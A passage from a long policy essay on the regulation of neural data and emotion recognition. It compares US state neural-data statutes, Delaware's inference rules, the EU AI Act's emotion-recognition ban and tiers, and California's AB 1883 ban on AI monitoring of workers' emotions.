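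Virginia's HB 654 would have classed neural data as biometric data and required consent to process them. A subcommittee voted 7 to 3 on 4 February to recommend setting the bill aside, according to VPAP's *HB654* (2026). LegiList's *HB 654* (2026) lists it as failed, with a last action on 18 February.

By July, five states had neural data laws, the original four and Vermont, according to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (2026). Bills in Alabama, Illinois and New York had not become law, although some improved on the earlier statutes. Illinois's SB 2994 used almost the same definitions as Montana's law but applied them to any organisation that sells neurotechnology to consumers or handles the data. It would also have barred employers from requiring workers to use neurotechnology and let individuals sue for at least $2,500 per negligent violation.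 Alabama's HB 263 borrowed Colorado's definitions but listed neural data separately from biological data, so the identification test would not have applied to neural data.

Delaware became the sixth state with a law on neural data on 2 September, when its governor signed HB 380. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* explains that from January 2027 companies there will need consent to process neural data and may process it only as far as reasonably necessary for their stated purpose. They may sell it only if the consumer agrees and the sale is strictly necessary for a product the consumer requested.

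The Delaware amendment also covers inferred data. According to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation*, an inference counts as sensitive when a company uses it "to reveal or identify" a sensitive category. This probably does not cover the camera that infers attention. Most sensitive categories describe a fact about the person, such as immigration status or pregnancy, which a company can work out from shopping or location records, but the law defines neural data by the method used to obtain them. A company that concludes from a user's messages that she is anxious has therefore not inferred neural data. Its conclusion is sensitive only if it reveals something else on the list, such as a medical condition.

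### The MIND Act and federal pre-emption

The MIND Act, a bill in Congress, would order the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to report on neural data and related data. According to CSIS, the report would cover the additional powers the FTC needs, best practices for companies, and the gaps left by existing laws such as HIPAA. The FTC would have to consult the White House science office. The bill would not itself require headset companies to ask for consent.

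Antonopoulos notes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive practices, including in the collection and sharing of neural data, and that its rule on notifying people about breaches of health data probably applies too. The FTC could easily pursue a company that promised to keep EEG recordings private and then sold them, but it would have a much harder time pursuing one that disclosed the sale in its privacy policy, because it has to prove unfairness or deception case by case.

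Federal law could also displace state rules. Truthout reported that the Senate removed a ten-year halt on state laws regulating AI from President Trump's budget bill before passing the bill on 1 July 2025. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so state AI laws remain in force unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

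Neural data laws may be less exposed to these efforts than other state rules on AI. Sean Pauzauskie, medical director of the Neurorights Foundation, told Truthout that the laws in Colorado, California and Montana aim to protect the data, not regulate the algorithms that use them. But he added that neurotechnology and AI are closely linked, and a broadly worded ban on state AI regulation could still affect how companies analyse brain signals. Delaware's rule on inferences would be an easier target because AI systems draw most of those inferences.

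### Source, inference or use

State neural data laws apply when a device measures the nervous system, regardless of what the company learns from the data or does with it. Critics would instead regulate the conclusions companies draw from the data or the purposes they use it for.

Supporters of a neural category value its clear boundary, an advantage Horiuchi also concedes. A company can usually tell whether its product contains electrodes, so it knows before launch whether it needs consent. Some cases, such as the wristband, are disputed, but legislators could settle them by naming EMG in the definition.

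A narrow category also lets governments act before an industry depends on the data. Robert McCombe of the UK's Information Commission, the data protection regulator, called the present "a rare opportunity" because few people yet use the latest commercial devices. LaCasse reports in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* that the regulator plans to consult the public on neurodata guidance in early 2027. Companies lose less from a consent rule, and have less reason to oppose it, if they have not yet built an advertising business on brain recordings. Jared Genser of the Neurorights Foundation recommends protecting neural data and the inferences drawn from them as sensitive from the start.

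Supporters also think that brain data are unusually revealing. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste write in *Mental privacy* that consumer devices worn on the scalp can infer inner language, attention, emotion and sexual orientation. Such devices record a blurred signal, so it is doubtful that they can support dependable conclusions about one person. But models trained on many people's recordings may extract more from the same signal, and companies could reanalyse old recordings they have stored.

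In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, the privacy scholar Daniel Solove (2026) accepts neural data as a legal category but considers it far too narrow. He criticises definitions that leave out the peripheral nervous system, as Connecticut's does. His larger objection is that legislators want to protect the privacy of the mind, but companies can learn a great deal about mental activity from data that have nothing to do with nerves. A wider definition would cover data from a wristband that senses peripheral nerve activity, but not search histories or messages to a chatbot. Solove therefore thinks the law must radically rethink how it regulates personal data in general.

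Solove (2026), in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, argues that AI undermines both of the usual tools of privacy law. A privacy notice cannot describe conclusions that a company will draw later, and a list of sensitive data fails when software can derive sensitive facts from ordinary ones. He sees a problem whether or not a law covers inferences. A company can work out a user's depression from her shopping without special consent if the law ignores inferences, but counting all data that might support one would make her shopping and nearly everything else sensitive.

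The problem Solove describes is less severe if a law counts only the inferences that a company actually draws. Under Delaware's wording, shopping records are ordinary data until someone uses them to identify a sensitive fact. This approach also fits the evidence on accuracy, because many inferences about a person's feelings that are possible in theory are too weak to treat as established facts. It is still hard to prove that a company drew an inference, since a language model can use one without recording it.

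Other proposals widen the category without making it cover everything. Patrick Magee, Marcello Ienca and Nita Farahany would regulate "cognitive biometrics", meaning neural data and other bodily and behavioural data that can be used to infer a mental state. The term is slightly confusing because researchers also use it for recognising people by their brain signals. This category would include the camera's readings of gaze and pupils, and it would remove the easiest way to avoid a neural data law. It is much broader than the right to mental privacy that Ienca proposed with Andorno in 2017. The World Economic Forum (2026) similarly holds that the boundary should depend on whether a system can make sensitive inferences about mental states, not on the device alone.

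A category based on possible inferences brings back some of the uncertainty that a category limited to neural data avoids. It might include every running watch, even one that only counts heartbeats. A law would need a test for how likely an inference must be before the data is covered, and companies would surely dispute that test.

José M. Muñoz, a researcher affiliated with Harvard, argues in his Transmitter essay *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026) that rules on use can protect people without halting research. A university and an advertiser may hold the same EEG file, for example, but only the advertiser wants to sell something to the person it came from. Muñoz is concerned that laboratories need to share and reuse brain recordings, and that states define these differently. He does not oppose protecting brain data, and he contributed to a brief on Girardi's side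 in the Emotiv case.

Rules of this kind already exist for other data. Connecticut's SB 4, which took effect on 1 October 2026, restricts surveillance pricing, the use of a customer's personal data to set their price (Snell & Wilmer, 2026). A similar rule could forbid companies from timing a sale to a person's low mood, whether they detect the mood with a headband or a camera.

Rules on the use of neural data are hard to write and enforce because lawmakers have to foresee harmful uses and regulators have to detect them inside a company's systems. Collection is easier to detect when it requires a visible device, such as a headband. Rules on use also apply only after the data has been collected. If collection is unrestricted, the recordings remain available to hackers, a future owner of the company and a future legislature with different views. This gives states a good reason to keep requiring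 consent before companies collect recordings from inside the skull or at the scalp, even if they also restrict use.

The OECD's October 2026 paper on neurodata governance supports adjusting rules to context. It draws on a study of 16 neurotechnology companies in six countries. According to LaCasse, the companies generally sort their data into physiological data, non-physiological data, inferred data and ancillary data such as device metadata. They use these types of data so differently that Christina Michelakaki, an OECD analyst, warned against "a one-size-fits-all approach". The paper also recommends that governments clarify how they classify neurodata and which company is responsible when data pass between several.

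Genser pointed to the finding that the 16 companies reported contact with medical device regulators, but almost none had dealt with a data protection authority. Sixteen companies are too few to represent the whole industry, but the finding suggests that many developers think of their products mainly as devices that must be safe. If so, a statute that names neural data may be useful simply because engineers would learn from it that privacy law applies to them.

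The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, thinks the whole debate about data is too narrow. In its statement of 8 September 2026, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, the group asks governments to look at "neuro-AI infrastructures", the devices, models, cloud services and business practices through which companies collect brain data and act on it. Like UNESCO, the group is concerned about closed loops between a system and its user. Such a loop can change how a person thinks even if no single recording in it is especially sensitive.

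This describes a steering assistant better than any of the four state definitions does, and the group compares the potential of these systems to that of large language models. But a law has to specify what a particular company must do, and a call for a "systemic approach" across many fields of regulation does not specify this. The group also acknowledges that many of the capabilities it discusses remain unevenly developed, and it wants rules proportionate to both present and plausible future capabilities.

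### The example assistant under the four laws

In the offer at home, only the wristband's signals might count as neural data. The user has the best chance of objecting under California law, if muscle signals count as a measurement of the peripheral nervous system. Her right to limit the use of sensitive data would then apply, because the company uses wrist tension to infer her mood. An average buyer expects the wristband to control devices, not to time sales offers. She could therefore tell the company to stop using her wrist signals for that purpose, if she ever learned of it. The company could then make the same offer using her chat and voice.

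The neural provisions in the other three states would not help her. Colorado's law covers only data used to identify people, and the company does not use the wrist signals that way. Connecticut's covers only data from the central nervous system. Montana's excludes motor activity and applies only to organisations that deal with genetic data. If the company replaced the wristband with an EEG headband, it would need her consent in Connecticut, and her right in California would be much clearer. The results in Colorado and Montana would probably not change.

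Older categories of data in the same statutes may protect her better than the neural data categories. Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Data Privacy Act Updates Go Into Effect This Year* (2026) reports that consumer health data in Connecticut now include personal data used to identify a person's mental health "condition, diagnosis or status". A note that her mood is lowest late on Sundays is not a diagnosis, but she could plausibly argue that it describes her mental health status. If a court agreed, the company would need her consent even if it had inferred her mood only from typed messages. Colorado's consent rule for sensitive inferences and Washington's act both raise the question of whether a low mood is a health condition.

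Colorado and Connecticut offer workers almost no protection, because their definitions of a consumer exclude people acting as employees. California's privacy act does cover workers at businesses large enough to fall under it. A worker there could try to limit her employer's use of electromyography (EMG) signals from her wrist, though it is uncertain whether these count as neural data. Her employer could still score her messages and voice for stress, and none of the four states' definitions of neural data covers a stress score derived from text.

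A provision of Delaware's amendment that doesn't mention neural data may protect the employee more than any of the four laws. From January 2027, a company that gives a third party a report about a Delaware resident for use in an important decision, including one about employment, must first sign a contract with the recipient. "Report" covers any communication of personal data, so a weekly stress score would qualify whether it came from a wristband or from typed messages. If the employer then denied her a promotion partly because of the score, it would have to notify her, describe the data it relied on and, where feasible, let her request a human review. She could also ask the assistant's company for her data and correct mistakes in it.

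The provision might not apply if the employer itself hired the company to score its staff, because the company might then count as the employer's contractor and not as a separate business sending a report to a third party. The duty to notify her begins only with an adverse decision, so a manager could read her scores for months before anyone had to tell her.

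## The EU AI Act's limits on emotion recognition

US state laws on neural data apply when a device measures nerves, so a company can often avoid them by changing the sensor. The EU's AI Act regulates emotion recognition whether the signal comes from a face, a voice or the brain. But these rules cover only inferences from biometric data, and they are much stricter in workplaces and schools than elsewhere.

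The EU AI Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it counts as high-risk, so the provider must meet duties such as risk management and human oversight. The deployer must also tell people that it is using emotion recognition on them. A shop that infers its customers' emotions from their faces would fall under both the high-risk rules and the duty to inform.

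| Tier | Who must comply | Start date | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban at work and in education (Article 5(1)(f)) | Provider and deployer | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| High-risk duties elsewhere (Annex III, point 1(c)) | Mainly the provider | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| Duty to inform people (Article 50(3)) | Deployer | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |

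For large companies the higher of the two amounts is the limit, and for small and medium-sized ones the lower.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them by 16 months in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because of difficulties with the technical standards that companies would follow, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Omnibus was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)), six days before the old deadline. It did not change the ban on emotion recognition or the start date of the duty to inform.

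### Biometric data in the AI Act and the GDPR

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one with "the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from biometric data. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines biometric data as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.

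The GDPR's definition of biometric data is similar to the AI Act's, but it also requires that the data allow or confirm the person's unique identification. A call centre that gauges callers' anger from their pitch and volume, without trying to recognise anyone, therefore processes biometric data under the AI Act but probably not under the GDPR. In *Zellmer*, the Ninth Circuit read a requirement like the GDPR's into Illinois's biometric act.

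Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that one of the AI Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its articles, says biometric data should be interpreted "in the light of" the GDPR, which counts data as biometric only if it can identify a person. If courts applied that condition, the ban would not cover emotion detectors that cannot identify people. An employer could then comply by choosing a sensor too crude to tell its workers apart. The European Commission rejects that reading, and its position fits the purpose of the ban better. But its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

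The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, list EEG as a possible source of biometric data, along with gait, eye tracking and heartbeats. They do not list EMG, but muscle activity is plainly a physiological characteristic, so a stress reading from an EMG wristband almost certainly counts as biometric data. The argument in US states over whether muscle signals are neural data does not arise under the Act.

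The AI Act's limits on emotion recognition apply to software that analyses typing only if it uses biometric data. If an employee types "Fine, I'll do it tonight," software that infers irritation from the speed and rhythm of her typing uses biometric data, but software that infers it from her words does not. The Commission's example of an excluded system analyses the tone of an article, but the same reasoning would exclude one that analyses her messages. In a 2026 draft on high-risk systems, the Commission also excluded stylometry, the statistical analysis of writing style, even though style is a form of behaviour and can identify an author.

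Article 5(1)(f) prohibits AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, without specifying the type of data. The Commission limited the ban to biometric data to keep it consistent with the other two tiers. A worker whose employer scanned her emails for frustration could ask a court to apply the article as written, but she would probably lose because the recital explaining the ban refers to systems that use biometric data.

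A system that analyses a speaker's pitch uses biometric data, but one that transcribes a call, deletes the audio and analyses only the transcript is probably working with text rather than biometric data. An employer could keep much of the benefit of voice monitoring this way, because language models can infer a good deal from words alone.

### Emotions, moods and physical states

The Act's recitals list emotions including happiness, sadness, anger, embarrassment and satisfaction, and the European Commission treats the list as open-ended. Software that detects an "angry attitude" from biometric data is still emotion recognition, so a vendor cannot avoid the rules by relabelling an emotion as an attitude. Recording a visible expression is not emotion recognition. A broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile, but software that infers from the smiles that they are happy is recognising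 emotions.

Pain and fatigue are outside the definition because the legislators classed them as physical states. They had in mind systems that warn pilots and drivers when they are getting tired. Bird & Bird's *What is an emotion recognition system under the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* suggests that the Act may target products marketed as able to read minds, rather than ones that detect simpler, externally visible signs.

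The same sign can indicate a physical state or an emotion. Drooping eyelids can mean that a worker is tired, which the Act allows an employer to detect, or bored, which it does not. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that this distinction is narrow and that the Act does not distinguish a mood from an emotion. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) have since partly addressed the problem by listing, as an example of emotion recognition, a smartwatch "mood monitor" that detects whether its wearer is sad, curious, happy or bored.

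The Commission seems to think the ban covers stress, although stress is not on the list of emotions and an employer might call it a physical state like fatigue. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission excludes general monitoring of stress and burnout from the ban's medical exception, which would be pointless if the ban did not cover stress.

Focus is harder to classify. The draft's definition of emotion recognition excludes systems that detect when a driver loses focus, but this exclusion is meant for drowsiness and sudden illness. However, the February 2025 guidelines mention monitoring pupils' attention as a use of emotion recognition. A school that tracked pupils' focus with EEG headphones would be using biometric data, and it could not be confident that focus would not count as an emotion.

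### The ban at work and in education

The European Commission interprets "workplace" broadly to include shops, cars, building sites and virtual spaces, and the ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. Education covers public and private institutions for students of any age, including those who learn online. The ban therefore applies to software that scores candidates' emotions in a video interview, or that tracks the emotional tone of a team's video calls, even if the aim is to prevent conflict.

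Customers have no such protection. A call centre may not track whether its employees sound angry, but it may track whether callers do, for example to help staff cope with angry callers. A supermarket may use cameras to spot customers who seem about to commit a robbery, as long as it does not track its employees and has sufficient safeguards. One microphone or camera often records both groups, so the employer has to separate their data, and the Commission gives little advice on how to do this.

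The guidelines also allow employees to use emotion recognition for their own training. A call-centre worker could practise sounding calmer with software that rates her voice, as long as the results do not reach the human resources department or affect her assessment or promotion. This allowance is not in the Act, and the worker can hardly check whether her employer follows these conditions.

The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. As the Future of Privacy Forum explains, the medical exception should cover only therapeutic uses of certified medical devices. The safety exception protects life and health but not property, so an employer cannot use it to look for thieves or fraudsters. The system must also meet an explicit need, and the employer may not reuse the data for another purpose.

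It is less clear whether the ban covers inferring intentions. The definition of emotion recognition mentions them, but Article 5(1)(f) does not. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the matter unclear, giving the example of software that predicts from an employee's face in meetings that she is about to resign. Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban covers intentions, and the Dutch data protection authority takes the same view. This is probably the better reading, because an employer would usually infer the resignation from the employee's unhappiness, which is an emotion.

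The ban is harder to apply to products with several functions. The Future of Privacy Forum asks whether it covers a tool that mainly transcribes meetings but can also infer emotions. The Commission suggests in a footnote that, for a product on sale, the ability to infer emotions may be enough for the ban to apply. Read literally, that would put most advanced voice assistants sold to offices at risk of being banned, since general-purpose models can label emotions without special training. A regulator is more likely to look at what the provider advertises and which features the employer switches on.

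### High-risk systems outside work and school

A high-risk system is legal, but its provider has to assess and reduce its risks, make sure that it performs as intended and allow for human oversight. The European Commission gives several examples in the draft guidelines:

- a police body camera that flags an "aggressive posture" from a person's gait and face;
- a game company's test system that measures players' excitement and frustration to improve the game;
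- cameras at a concert that send security staff to parts of the crowd where the mood is turning aggressive;
- the smartwatch, even if it shows the results only to its wearer.

The smartwatch is the most significant example for consumer products. The Commission considers inferring emotions intrusive whoever sees the result, though a smartwatch maker might argue that a person who chooses to track her own moods needs no protection. The Commission's view seems strict for a watch that deletes its readings every night, but the maker can later issue a software update that starts sharing new readings.

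These examples are provisional. The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, extended the consultation to 23 July, and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). The guidelines still appeared to be a draft in early December.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider defines in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The Act lets providers exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people. An assistant that keeps a record of its user's moods almost certainly profiles that user. A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by dividing the work between several programs. If one program labels moods and another acts on the labels, the Commission would assess them together. It applies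 the same principle to AI agents that work as a group.

Companion chatbots are not automatically high-risk. The draft says one might be if its provider intends it to infer emotions from voice or video calls. A companion that only exchanges text falls outside this category, even if it closely tracks the user's feelings.

The delay could last well beyond December 2027 for products already on sale by then. The high-risk duties will apply to such a product only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Companies therefore have a reason to launch emotion recognition products early. The delay may be short for an AI assistant because providers often replace the underlying models, but providers could argue that a new model is not a significant design change.

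The Act treats biometric categorisation, which assigns people to groups, separately from emotion recognition. Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, sexual orientation, sex life, religious or philosophical beliefs, political views or trade union membership. This ban applies everywhere, not only at work. Systems that infer other protected characteristics, such as ethnic origin or health, are high-risk. Inferring age or gender is neither banned nor high-risk in itself, so a shop may guess a customer's gender from typing rhythm to choose advertisements.

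Categorisation matters for emotional data because the line between a low mood and an illness is not always clear. A smartwatch that uses its wearer's voice to place her in a group of people with depression is inferring health data. The system would be high-risk whether its maker called the result a health category or an emotion.

### The duty to inform people

Until December 2027, only the duty to inform, one of the three tiers, applies outside workplaces and schools. In its final transparency guidelines of 20 July 2026, the European Commission (2026) gives the example of a computer game that records players' faces to capture their emotions. The company could inform players with a pop-up before the game starts, but not with a sentence in the terms of use. People must be informed no later than their first exposure to the system, and the duty applies even if the company analyses a recording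 afterwards. Police can use some systems without telling the people concerned.

The AI Act requires a deployer to disclose that an emotion recognition system is operating, but not to explain why. The GDPR separately requires companies to disclose the purposes for which they process personal data. Giving notice does not make an unlawful system lawful, so an employer cannot use it to get around the ban.

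The duty to notify falls on deployers, and people who use AI for purely personal purposes do not count as deployers. A man wearing glasses that read his date's emotions therefore does not have to tell her. The glasses' maker would have to tell her only if it was also a deployer, which the European Commission defines by responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used. If the glasses do all the analysis on the device, for the wearer alone, the maker could plausibly deny that responsibility. In that case nobody would have to notify the woman, although she is the person the rule should protect.

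### The Budapest Bank decision and enforcement so far

European regulators were already acting against emotion recognition under the GDPR before the AI Act. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority ruled against Budapest Bank, which had used AI to detect the emotions of employees and customers from their voices. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the decision as a forerunner of the AI Act's ban.

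The GDPR allows a company to process personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that people's own interests and rights do not override. A bank may have a legitimate interest in knowing which calls went badly. But the authority held that employees' interests had to be weighed separately, because their subordinate position makes them vulnerable. It found that the bank had breached several GDPR principles, fined it and ordered it to stop analysing emotions in its voice recordings.

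The authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data rather than biometric data, and examined their use more strictly because of the risks of AI. The GDPR can therefore restrict emotion recognition without a finding that a recording identifies anyone, and the same reasoning could extend to written messages.

If the bank used the same system today, the AI Act would ban it from analysing its employees' emotions. The bank could still analyse its customers' emotions if it told them, and from December 2027 the system would also have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Hungarian order therefore protected customers more than the AI Act alone does. Both laws apply, however, so a bank that complies with the AI Act may still break the GDPR.

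No regulator appears to have publicly fined anyone for emotion recognition under the AI Act by early December 2026. Denmark's digital agency finished its first inspections for prohibited AI practices in September (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)). It inspected telemarketing, among other industries, but the Act prohibits many practices besides emotion recognition. In October, the Act faced what Euronews called its first enforcement test, which concerned incidents at AI laboratories (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026)).

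National authorities enforce the Act for most AI systems, but Orrick explains that under the Omnibus the Commission's AI Office alone supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A complaint about a large AI company's assistant would usually go to the AI Office, while one about an employer's use of another company's software would go to a national authority. Anyone may complain, but unlike Illinois's biometric act, the AI Act does not let individuals sue for fixed damages, though consumer organisations can bring collective actions under it.

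### Whether the ban would survive accurate systems

*Recital 44* of the Act gives two reasons for the ban. The first is that the science is weak. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations, so the systems are unreliable and may discriminate. The second is that workers and students have less power than employers and schools, which could use these intrusive systems to treat them badly.

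The first reason is sound for now, since a single recording of a face is poor evidence of what someone feels. But even if detectors became nearly perfect, the ban would remain, because Article 5(1)(f) has no exemption for accurate systems. Only new legislation could lift it. The Commission must assess every year whether the list of prohibited practices needs to change, and vendors would surely cite good test results in that review.

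The weakness of the science also does not explain where the ban applies. If emotion recognition does not work, it should not work on customers or suspects either, yet the Act permits its use on them. The medical and safety exceptions are even harder to explain this way, since mistakes in those fields can be especially harmful. Caso (2025) criticises the Act on this ground in *In the name of security (against science)*, calling such a narrow ban a reversal of the precautionary principle. Marda and Jakubowska, of the campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and EDRi, regard the technology as both pseudo-scientific and incompatible with human rights, so better detectors would address only part of their objection.

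Unequal power explains the ban's limits much better. A customer who dislikes being analysed can usually hang up or go elsewhere, whereas an employee may lose her job if she objects. A more accurate detector would not change that, and it would be worse for a worker who is hiding her distress. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* likewise connects the imbalance of power to risks for workers' rights to data protection and to health and safety, independently of doubts about the science.

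Even an accurate detector takes away such a worker's choice to hide how she feels from a manager she doesn't trust. Supporters of the technology could reply that it might help her by prompting a decent manager to lighten her load. Some managers would do so, but she can tell a manager she trusts without a detector. The exception already allows therapeutic use where there is a real medical need.

The argument from power justifies a wider ban than the legislators adopted. People stopped by the police or applying for a bank loan are also in a weak position, but the Act classifies emotion recognition in those settings as high-risk rather than banning it. And if the ban is justified by the employer's power over the worker, it should not matter whether the employer infers her distress from her voice or from her emails, yet the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as her voice.

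### The example assistant under the three tiers

| | With voice and wristband | With text alone |
|---|---|---|
| The offer at home | Legal under these rules, but the company must tell the user about emotion recognition, and high-risk duties apply from December 2027 | None of the three tiers applies |
| The report at work | Banned unless a medical or safety exception applies | Not banned, but probably high-risk from December 2027 because it monitors workers |

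In the example of the subscription offer at home, the company develops the assistant and decides to use the mood note for its own sales, so it is probably both provider and deployer. Since August 2026, it has had to tell the user that it is recognising her emotions. The AI Act does not require this notice to mention that the company will offer her a subscription when her mood is lowest. The GDPR probably requires the company to disclose that purpose, but it might do so only in a privacy policy that she never reads.

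The high-risk duties would require the company to assess its system's risks, and an honest assessment would include the risk of exploiting a user's low moods. These duties would not forbid the offer, but the Act's separate ban on manipulative AI would if its conditions were met.

The company might claim that the assistant is meant only for natural conversation and that any sensitivity to tone is incidental. A stored mood note and a rule for timing offers would make that claim hard to believe. The claim would be more convincing if the assistant only answered a tired voice more gently and didn't record a mood, though such an assistant could still learn to mention the subscription at the right moment.

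In the case of the report at work, the employer breaks the ban by using the stress score. The company also breaks it if it supplies the assistant for that purpose. The ban applies even if the worker is at home, because the Dutch authority counts home working as part of the workplace. The employer's best defence would be that tense muscles and fast speech reveal a physical state, not an emotion, but the Commission's position on stress monitoring suggests that this defence would fail.

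Under the Commission's interpretation, the ban does not apply if the assistant calculates the score only from typed messages. The system could still be high-risk under another part of Annex III, which covers AI systems meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour and does not mention biometric data. From December 2027, the provider would have to manage the system's risks and allow for human oversight, but the employer could keep reading the score. EU countries may close this gap, because Article 2(11) allows national laws and collective agreements that protect workers better than the Act does.

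## California's ban on AI monitoring of workers' emotions and nervous systems

California's AB 1883, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools on employees for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state" or for collecting neural data. Its text does not limit the ban on emotional inference to data from voices or faces. An employer in the EU can probably avoid the AI Act's workplace ban by inferring moods from written messages instead.

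Employers must comply with the law from 1 January 2027, because it specifies no start date and such laws in California take effect on the following 1 January. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) gives the same date.

### Who and what the law covers

The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), defines a workplace surveillance tool as almost any system that gathers information about employees without a person watching them directly. This information can include biometrics, communications and working time. Associations of public employers complained that the definition covers ID badges and chat platforms such as Slack. The definition does cover them, but an employer breaks the law only by using such a tool, with AI, for one of the two banned purposes.

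AB 1883 defines an employer as anyone who employs people or controls their wages, hours or working conditions, even through an agent. The definition includes state and local governments, public universities, and businesses that get their labour through contractors, with no minimum size. California's consumer privacy act, which SB 1223 amended to include neural data, covers only certain for-profit businesses, so AB 1883 protects many workers whom that act leaves out.

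AB 1883 does not cover independent contractors or, apparently, job applicants, whom the EU ban covers. But the California law has no exception for consent, so a signed release of the kind Illinois employers can require would not protect an employer that scores its employees' moods.

The ban exempts work on aircraft for the national airspace and on products or services for defence, national security or space. The exemption applies only where the employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal law, regulation or binding contract, so an aerospace company could not rely on the exemption to monitor moods in its payroll office.

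### From introduction to signature

Assemblymember Isaac Bryan introduced AB 1883 in February 2026, after his broader bill failed in 2025. Amendments later removed most of its contents. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) collects every version.

| | March 2026 | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | Ban on AI that infers them from biometric data and physical state | Ban on using AI to infer them, with no type of data specified |
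| Neural data | Ban on collection | Ban on collection with AI tools |
| Facial recognition | Allowed only for unlocking devices and secure areas | No limit |
| Gait recognition | Banned | No limit |
| Union activity, religion and other protected matters | Ban on inferring them | No limit |
| People protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Lawsuits by workers | Allowed | Provision deleted |
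| Labor Commissioner | Must enforce | May enforce |

In May, the Assembly narrowed the limit on facial recognition to a ban on using the technology to draw inferences for firing or disciplining workers. On 2 July, the Senate removed that ban, along with the limit on gait. On 13 August, in the Senate Appropriations Committee, Bryan gave up the workers' right to sue.

A smaller change on 21 August affects general-purpose AI. Until then, the bill covered tools "capable of" recognising emotions. That could have barred employers from using most chatbots for any kind of monitoring, since chatbots can guess a mood from a few sentences. The final law covers only tools that an employer uses to recognise emotions. The Senate passed it by 28 votes to 9 and the Assembly by 56 to 8.

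The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill, and unions of teachers, nurses and firefighters supported it, as did privacy groups. The California Chamber of Commerce, the technology association TechNet, hospitals, grocers, and associations of cities and counties opposed it. The amendments met several of their objections, especially those about security cameras and lawsuits.

### Monitored workers and the employers' case

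Supporters could cite products already on the market. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026) quotes a letter in which the union federation described software from Verint, formerly Cogito, at the insurers MetLife and Humana. The software checked whether call-centre workers sounded happy and receptive, and reported to supervisors which of them had needed the most prompting. Emotiv, the company that Girardi sued in Chile, told CalMatters that three companies had used its technology in what it called experiments: SAP to personalise training, Dell to schedule breaks, and the property company JLL to compare office layouts (LAist's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?*).

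There is less evidence on how such monitoring affects workers. The Senate's privacy committee cited Cornell University research which found that people complain more, produce less and are more inclined to quit when AI monitors them, unless they see the technology as helping them to improve. The research also found that they feel a greater loss of autonomy than under human supervision. The committee's summary gives no sample or effect sizes, and the research covers AI monitoring in general, which measures much besides facial expression and tone of voice.

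The committee also cited the federal Government Accountability Office, which reported that constant surveillance can worsen stress and anxiety. One call-centre worker blamed sales pressure and managers' ability to monitor her for "an enormous amount of stress". If her experience is typical, a stress detector could cause some of the stress it measures. But we can't tell from her account how much of the stress came from monitoring rather than sales targets, and neither source isolates the effect of inferring emotions. The case for the ban therefore rests more on privacy and the employer's power than on measured harm.

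Employers argued that a blanket ban would block legitimate tools, such as those that detect unsafe driving, shouting, theft or inappropriate behaviour towards customers. Much of this monitoring remains legal, because software can detect a swerving truck or a call for help without inferring what anyone feels. Burger King's headset assistant, Patty, is probably legal too. According to HR Dive, it recognises when employees use friendly phrases, and software can detect a "thank you" without inferring the speaker's mood. A camera that looks for nervous employees is riskier, because the California Assembly's *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026) gives a security camera that can detect unease as an example of what the Labor Commissioner might pursue.

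Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, replied that employers can do all these tasks equally well by other means. This claim is least convincing for fatigue detection, because a tired miner or truck driver can kill someone, and the SmartCap headband is designed to detect fatigue from EEG before that happens. Its maker also lets the employer store and analyse the readings, so a safety device can easily become a record of each worker's alertness.

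### The sentence on safety

Whether employers may keep using SmartCap depends on one badly written sentence, under which the two bans do not stop an employer from using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of those bans.

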